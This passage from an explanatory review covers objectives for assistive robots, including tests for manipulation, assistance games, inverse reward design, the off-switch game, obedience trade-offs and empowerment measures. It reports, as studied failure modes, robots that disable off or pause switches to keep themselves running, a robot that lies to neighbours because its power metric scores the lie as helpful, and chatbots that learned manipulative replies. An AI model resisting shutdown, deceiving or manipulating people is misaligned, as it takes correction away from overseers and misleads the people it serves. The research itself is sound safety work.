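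Errors can also become harder to find. A cook who uses tomatoes because the robot blocks the onions may appear to prefer tomatoes, and a robot that learns from this behaviour will become more confident in its mistake.

A robot's influence makes a wrong objective worse only if it changes the person's choice. Some harm involves no influence, as when a robot with poor vision breaks glasses.

Carroll and colleagues argue that building robots to take no account of their influence on people doesn't remove that influence. They compare it to trying to make a system fair by hiding people's race or sex from it. Sagheb and colleagues likewise consider influence inevitable when robots and people interact. The chatbots trained on approval, for example, had no separate model of how users' minds change, but training reinforced whatever replies got good ratings, and some of those were manipulative.

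A planner that treats drivers as moving obstacles will still affect them by accident, but it can't search for the manoeuvre that frightens them most effectively, because it predicts the same reaction to every manoeuvre. A planner that accurately predicts drivers' responses can find that manoeuvre, and will use it if the objective rewards the result. But a designer could also use those predictions to penalise frightening drivers. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, while one with little power over them may have none. It may therefore be safer to limit what a robot can do to people than to limit what it knows about them.

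### Tests for telling help from manipulation

A designer who wants to allow helpful influence and forbid manipulation needs a way to tell them apart. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* proposes looking at whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether the influence does harm.

An incentive to change people's behaviour is too broad a test for manipulation. A robot that turns a mug so that someone will grip it better also scores higher when that person's behaviour changes. Testing for intent has a similar problem. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a definition under which a system intends an effect if it can be understood as planning for how its behaviour affects some objective. The mug robot meets this definition, but a chatbot that learned flattery by trial and error might not clearly meet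 it.

Covertness is central to many definitions of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by AI as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. The robot that brings one plate fits this definition. But people often don't notice helpful influence either, such as when a robot holds a screwdriver so that its handle is free. A robot can also coerce someone openly, by blocking their way. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a useful proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire.

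A more demanding check is whether the robot would still influence the person after explaining its behavior. A person would stop helping the plate-carrying robot if it said it could easily carry two plates, but would still take the screwdriver's handle if the other robot explained why it left the handle free. This check also has weaknesses, since people may reject good help because they dislike being steered, and some manipulative designs keep working on people who know about them.

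*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* measures how far people's beliefs shift during a conversation and whether a warning about manipulative tactics reduces the shift. Belief shift is easy to measure, but a sound argument also changes beliefs, so identifying manipulation also requires judging how the system produced the shift.

Harm seems the most relevant criterion, but measuring it requires a standard, which brings back the question of whose preferences count, Bob's before or after. Carroll and colleagues try to avoid choosing. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as the machine doing nothing:

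$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $\pi$ is the machine's policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is inaction, and $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward under preferences $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, the machine picks one that can't be made better under some preferences without becoming worse under others. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails because it scores lower than doing nothing under his original preferences.

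The test is very cautious. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, and the same would hold for the therapy robot whose patient hates the first exercises, since the numbers are identical. The test would also be restrictive in the mug handover. If pose A is the default, changing to pose B leaves a greedy person better off by 3 and someone who values immediate comfort worse off by 1. A robot that had to pass the test for both kinds of person would keep offering pose A, even if it were 95% sure that the person was greedy.

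Inaction can also be hard to define. A chatbot can stay silent, but a car in moving traffic affects the drivers behind it whether it brakes, accelerates or holds its speed. The designer also has to estimate how the person would have changed without the machine, because people's preferences change anyway. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained models on people's answers to moral questions. For participants whose preferences shifted, the models' errors grew over time in three of four settings. A robot that measured its influence by comparing such a person's views before and after working with it could count changes it didn't cause.

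## Objectives that leave the goal to the person

A robot handing over a mug can do harm if its designers decide in advance whether a person's choice of grip is a mistake or a preference. Some objectives avoid this decision. A designer can make the person's own reward the robot's objective and have the robot learn what that reward is. Or the designer can reward the robot for keeping many goals achievable for the person, regardless of which goal the person has.

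### Sharing a reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Together they try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

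Here $s_t$ is the state, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the robot's actions, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\theta$ represents what the person cares about. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person.

The robot helps the person get what they want without adopting their desires as its own. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to get coffee for that person, not for itself.

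In the paper's example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. It acts only once, so it has nothing more to learn and needs only its average estimate of $\theta$.

| Robot's average estimate of θ | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
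| 0.25 | **67.5** | 50 | 22.5 |
| 0.50 | 45 | **50** | 45 |
| 0.75 | 22.5 | 50 | **67.5** |

When the estimate is between 4/9 and 5/9, the robot's best action is to make some of each, because making only one kind would risk producing 90 of the wrong thing. Outside that range, its best action is to make only one kind.

The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot acts. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. If they make two paperclips, the robot infers that they strongly prefer paperclips and makes 90 more, for a total reward of 47.8. If they make one of each item, their own two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The person therefore gets more reward by teaching the robot than by doing what would be best if they were alone.

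Few people have preferences this close to even, so in this example teaching adds only about 0.3 to the average reward. Teaching mattered much more when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot learning which parts of a map someone valued. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while an instructive one also visited other good spots. Across 500 simulated people, switching from expert to instructive demonstrations reduced the reward the robot later missed from 11.3 to 0.2 when the map had three relevant features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when it had ten. A program computed these demonstrations, and real people may not teach so well.

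The robot also has an incentive to learn $\theta$, because knowing it raises the robot's reward. The objective therefore doesn't need the separate term for gathering information that some driving robots use.

The researchers show that the game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, in which $\theta$ is part of the hidden state. This is much easier to solve than a general game with private information, but exact solutions are still hard to find for large problems. The solution assumes that the person and the robot can agree on their strategies beforehand.

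AssistanceZero, a 2025 method by Laidlaw and colleagues, extended the approach to a building task in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. It plans ahead using a neural network that predicts the person's actions and rewards. In a study with people, its assistant reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings. Household robots pose a further problem, because nobody can list all the goals a person might have at home. Patel and Chernova wrote in 2026 that the closest such work on coordinating a robot's actions with a person's was limited to simulations with known rewards.

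### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat this function as evidence about what its designer wanted, and consider where the designer expected it to work. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they considered. If the written weights are $\tilde w$ and the expected environment is $\tilde M$, the probability that the designer really wanted weights $w$ is

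$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

The vector $\tilde\phi$ describes the behaviour that the written reward produces in the expected environment, such as how much grass the robot crosses. The constant $\beta$ is higher for a more skilled designer, and $Z(w)$ corrects for how well other written rewards would have done.

In the paper's example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour during testing, so the written reward contains no evidence about lava. The robot should stay uncertain about lava, even if the designer's formula gives it a weight of zero.

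Being uncertain isn't enough to make a robot careful. Suppose a household robot comes to a freshly varnished floor that its designer never considered. Crossing it saves 4 units of time, and the robot thinks that the floor itself is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises its average reward crosses. If it plans for the worst case, it expects a total of −6 and goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this more cautious rule:

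$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w}\; w\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a path and $\phi(\xi)$ describes what the robot encounters on it. The rule also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold. The researchers suggest asking the designer in such cases.

In grid simulations, the robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a program first classified every surface as grass, dirt or target. The literal robot did worse because the program sometimes classified lava as a target. The other robot had to infer the designer's reward from behaviour planned on these classifications instead of the raw readings, which made the inference harder. The method can also fail if the designer's real reward isn't among those the robot considers.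 All the designers were simulated, so it is unclear how well the method would handle real designers' errors.

### Why an uncertain robot may accept being switched off

A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue that objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how the robot's uncertainty about the person's reward can remove this reason. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it continue or switches it off.

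Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person lets an action of value $U$ go ahead. The benefit of waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

A person who never errs allows the action only when $U$ is positive. Waiting then can't reduce the average reward, and it raises that average whenever the robot thinks the action could be either helpful or harmful. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would never help.

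In an invented example, the robot's action is worth 10 if it is helpful and −20 if it is harmful. People who err are noisily rational, so they are more likely to make the right decision when more is at stake.

| | Helpful action allowed | Harmful action allowed | Average value if the robot is 80% sure it is helpful | Average value if it is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a person who never errs | 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 9.9 |
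| Wait for a person with β = 0.1 | 73% | 12% | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Wait for a person with β = 0.05 | 62% | 27% | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Act at once | – | – | 4.0 | 9.7 |

At 80%, the robot should wait for the person with $\beta = 0.1$ but not for the more error-prone one. At 99%, it shouldn't wait for either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

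If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the benefit becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

The slope $\pi'(U)$ measures how much more willing the person is to allow an action when it is worth more. $P(C)$ is the probability that they overrule the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the person's judgement, and the second is what the robot would lose if they overruled it at random.

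A designer could make the robot wait more often by exaggerating its uncertainty, but this would make it less useful. In the researchers' calculations, the average reward was highest when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Exaggerated uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a fine balance, in which too much certainty weakens the robot's incentive to defer and too much uncertainty makes it inefficient.

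The game leaves out other ways to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. The robot leaves the switch working only because it can learn from the person's decision. A wrongly confident robot expects to learn little from that decision, so it has the least reason to keep the switch when people need it most.

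### What obedience costs when people make mistakes

The same problem arises with ordinary orders. Suppose someone always wants tea in the morning but says "coffee" by mistake one day in five. A robot that follows every order brings the right drink 80% of the time, while one that has learned the person's preference can bring tea every day.

But if the person does want coffee on cold mornings, an obedient robot would be right every time. A robot whose model leaves out the weather might treat the coffee orders as slips, bring tea every day, and be right only 80% of the time.

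Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse this trade-off. In their model, a person gives an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. Each action has several features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The robot estimates the weights from the person's orders. The researchers define the autonomy advantage as the average reward the robot gains by using its own judgement instead of obeying:

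$$\Delta_n = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_n, a_R) - R(s_n, o_n)\big]$$

Here $o_n$ is the $n$th order and $a_R$ is the robot's action. If the best robot's model is correct, it never does worse on average than an obedient robot. It obeys every order only if the person never errs. As it learns the weights, it ends up following only the orders that are best for the person. People who make more mistakes gain more from such a robot in the long run, but it learns their preferences more slowly.

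Milli and colleagues then gave simulated robots incorrect models of the person.

| Error in the robot's model | Effect on obedience | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out features the person cares about | Obeys less than it should | Can do worse than an obedient robot |
| Includes irrelevant features | Obeys more than with the correct model | Still does better than an obedient robot |
| Wrong estimate of how often the person errs | None, if the robot uses the maximum-likelihood weights | None, if the robot uses those weights |

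The maximum-likelihood weights are those that make the person's past orders most probable. If the robot misjudges how noisy the orders are, all of these weights grow or shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. If the robot instead combines the orders with its initial beliefs about the weights, the ranking can change, because the assumed noise determines how quickly the orders outweigh those beliefs. Using initial beliefs is therefore the best method when the robot's model is correct, but it can be less robust to errors in the model.

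A robot can sometimes detect that its model is missing something. For example, it might describe routes through a house only by time and energy use, and assume that people want less of both. Then someone orders it to take a slower route that also uses more energy, because a baby is sleeping near the faster one. No weights that the model allows for time and energy can explain this order.

Milli and colleagues turn this idea into a test. For the first ten orders, the robot always obeys. It also calculates which action it would have chosen if it had estimated the weights from each order alone. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always choose the ordered action when that order is its only evidence. If the calculated actions often differ from the orders, the robot treats its model as missing features and keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one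 without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

The test would probably miss a mistake that someone makes consistently, such as always picking the mug grip that is easiest now, because those choices also fit a preference for immediate comfort.

An override can limit the damage when a robot wrongly refuses an order. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) discusses a robot taxi whose passenger orders an illegal U-turn to get to hospital faster. The paper proposes a chain of command that lets the user overrule the machine's objection. The U-turn also affects other road users, but a game with only one person's reward leaves out their interests.

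### Counting what a person could do

A robot can also help without estimating what someone wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens. For a person in state $s$ who takes a sequence of $T$ actions, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

$A$ is the sequence of actions, $S_T$ is the final state, and $I$ is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different final states the person could reach.

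For example, suppose someone stands on a five-by-five grid and can move one cell or stay put on each of two turns.

| Situation | Cells they could end up in | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the centre, with nothing in the way | 13 | 3.7 bits |
| In a corner, with nothing in the way | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| In a corner, after a robot moves one of two blocks by one cell | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| In a corner, with blocks on both sides | 1 | 0 bits |

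A robot can raise a trapped person's empowerment from 0 to 1.6 bits without knowing where they want to go. Empowerment depends on how much the person's actions affect where they end up, as well as on how many places they could end up in. If a machine moved the person to a random cell whatever they did, they could end up anywhere but their empowerment would be zero.

Du and colleagues add this measure, with a weight $c_{\text{emp}}$, to whatever else the robot has to achieve:

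$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

They compared their robot with robots that infer the goal, using a simulated person trapped in the middle of a grid by four heavy blocks, which the robot could move. The step counts include only trials in which the person reached the goal.

| Robot | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers which of two goals is right, true goal included | 100% | 2.57 |
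| Infers which of two goals is right, true goal missing | 55% | 3.30 |
| Treats every cell as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The goal-inferring robots failed when they pushed a block onto the real goal. The simulated person waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, so neither did anything useful again. A real person would probably point or complain, so goal inference may fail less often with real people than it did in this experiment. The experiment still illustrates why empowerment can be safer when the list of goals is wrong, and how much slower it can be when the list is right.

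### Landing a simulated spacecraft

Du and colleagues also tested their approach with 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which players use thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A program called a copilot could change the player's commands but wasn't given the flags' location. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot that had an empowerment term and 50 with one that didn't. People landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the empowerment term and 17% without it.

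The copilot with the empowerment term learned to steady the craft and slow it down, which made it easier to steer. People agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier (an average of 6.4 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.55). They also rated it higher for control (4.7 compared with 3.6), but this difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Some commented that they had less control over sideways movement.

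This copilot maximised an approximation of empowerment, because true empowerment takes too long to compute during a game. It simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the final positions varied. This shortcut assumes that random disturbances are similar everywhere. If they aren't, a robot could mistake an uncontrollable situation for one with many options.

The copilot's reward also included successful landings, so the study tested empowerment as an addition to a task reward. When empowerment was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing removes most of the player's options. A robot rewarded only for preserving a person's options may therefore prevent the person from acting on any of them.

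*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) later used the game to test a different way of helping players without taking over. Its eight participants landed at the goal only 14% of the time without help. They preferred the new method to a baseline copilot for ease of use, control and autonomy. This result supports leaving control to people, but the method doesn't use empowerment, so it doesn't show that empowerment is the best way to do that.

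### Measuring power by the goals people can reach

Empowerment as Du and colleagues define it assumes that people can make full use of their options. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace it with a measure that takes people's mistakes into account. They developed it further in Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. In the 2026 version, a person's power is

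$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

Here $C_g$ is the probability that the person would reach goal $g$ if they had that goal, discounted for delay. The exponent $\zeta$ is above 1, so reliable options get more weight. With $\zeta = 2$, a person who can reach either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power, while a person with four possible goals but only a 50% chance of reaching whichever one they choose has 0 bits.

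The robot adds up power across people and over time in a way that most protects those who have little. With one common setting, for example, no gain in power for one person who already has a choice between two options can outweigh taking away someone else's last such choice. The robot picks better actions with higher probability instead of always picking the one with the highest total, because the measure may leave out something important.

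Heitzig and Potham derive several predictions from small mathematical models. One concerns how many options a robot should offer. If a noisily rational person chooses from $k$ options, each of which achieves a different goal, the best number is approximately

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, this gives about six.

| Options offered | Chance of choosing the one they want | Power |
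|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |

Twenty options give this person about as much power as two, because they so often pick the wrong one. The standard empowerment measure would always score the longer menu higher. However, a 40% error rate with six options would be unacceptable for many tasks. The calculation counts a wrong choice only as a missed goal, even if the choice causes harm.

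The same measure can make a robot ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1%. If the robot obeys the first order, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 89.1%. If it asks for one confirmation, and starts again when the two answers conflict, the chance is 96.4%. With two confirmations, it is 95.8%. The 2025 paper says the robot would ask back twice with these numbers, but the formula in the 2026 paper gives one confirmation after the original order.

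The robot also benefits from promising what it will do, for example by labelling a button and always responding to it in the same way, because people can plan better if they know what the button does. The 2025 model strengthens this incentive by assuming that people expect the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic.

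### When the robot protects its own usefulness

A robot with this objective would usually let people pause it, since being able to pause it is one of their options. But it would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. Heitzig and Potham also find that the robot might disable the pause button if it expected people to press the button too often or to lose too much power while the robot was off.

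The robot in the off-switch game waits because the person may know that its action is harmful. A power-preserving robot instead compares what people can do with and without it, so if it overestimates its own usefulness, it may resist being paused when it is doing harm.

The objective could also favour deception. The 2025 paper warns that a robot might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would make it harder for them to reach their goals, and the 2026 paper repeats the warning. For example, two neighbours might each be willing to clear a shared path only if they expect the other to help. A robot could tell each that the other has already agreed, which would get them both to start. Both neighbours could then use the path, so the measure would score the lie as helpful. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for differences between what people believe about each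 other and what the robot's model predicts.

The experimental evidence for this objective is slight. In the 2025 paper, a robot shared a small grid with one simulated person, and a locked door blocked the person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, without any information about the person's goal. The experiment shows that the objective can produce a helpful sequence of actions, but it doesn't test confirmations, promises or deception. The researchers call for tests with real people and for independent attempts to find failures.

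### Correcting mistakes without knowing the goal

The two kinds of objective require different information and fail in different ways.

| | Learning the person's reward | Preserving the person's options |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot needs | A list of possible rewards that includes the real one, and a model of how people act on them | A model of what people can cause, and a list of outcomes that count as different |
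| How it can correct a mistake | By overruling or compensating for a choice that conflicts with the learned reward | By making slips rarer or easier to reverse |
| Typical failure | It confidently pursues the wrong goal | It keeps options open when the person wants to finish |

Heitzig and Potham's power measure also needs a model of how people would act if they had each possible goal. Using it doesn't require guessing what someone wants now, but it still depends on knowing how they make mistakes.

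In the invented mug handover, both poses leave the person two grips, so a robot that only counts grips has no reason to choose the pose that spares someone who plans short-sightedly later discomfort. The power measure could rank that pose higher if "put the mug on the shelf comfortably" were one of the goals and the robot's model included the person's short-sightedness. An assistance-game robot that had learned how much the person minded each discomfort could weigh the immediate one against the later one, but it would need the same model to avoid mistaking a short-sighted choice for a preference.

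A robot that learns the person's goal may still keep other options open. For example, obstacles might block the paths to two rooms, and the robot might have time either to clear one path completely or to clear both partly. If it clears one completely, the person's cost is 1 to reach that room and 10 to reach the other. If it clears both partly, the cost is 3 for either room. When the robot gives a probability $p$ to the person wanting the first room, clearing only that path has an average cost of $10-9p$, so the robot should work on both paths until $p$ exceeds about 78%. An option-preserving robot would still work on both at 99%, for a cost of 3 instead of an average of about 1.1.

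An assistance-game robot with reliable beliefs about the person's goal keeps options open for as long as this helps the person. The argument for directly rewarding the robot for keeping options open depends on those beliefs being unreliable, for instance because the person wants to go to a third room that isn't on the robot's list. Heitzig and Potham suggest combining the two approaches by having the robot start with equal weight on all goals and gradually give more weight to those the person seems to have. Du and colleagues also propose a hybrid, since their goal-inferring robots could have escaped their failures by switching to empowerment and moving the block off the goal.

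A combined robot would still have to decide how quickly to narrow its list of possible goals. It gives up much of the benefit of knowing the goal if it narrows the list too slowly, but narrowing it too quickly may rule out what the person wants or hold them to a goal they have since abandoned. The basic assistance game assumes that the person's reward never changes, so a robot that follows this model closely could treat a real change of mind as another mistake.
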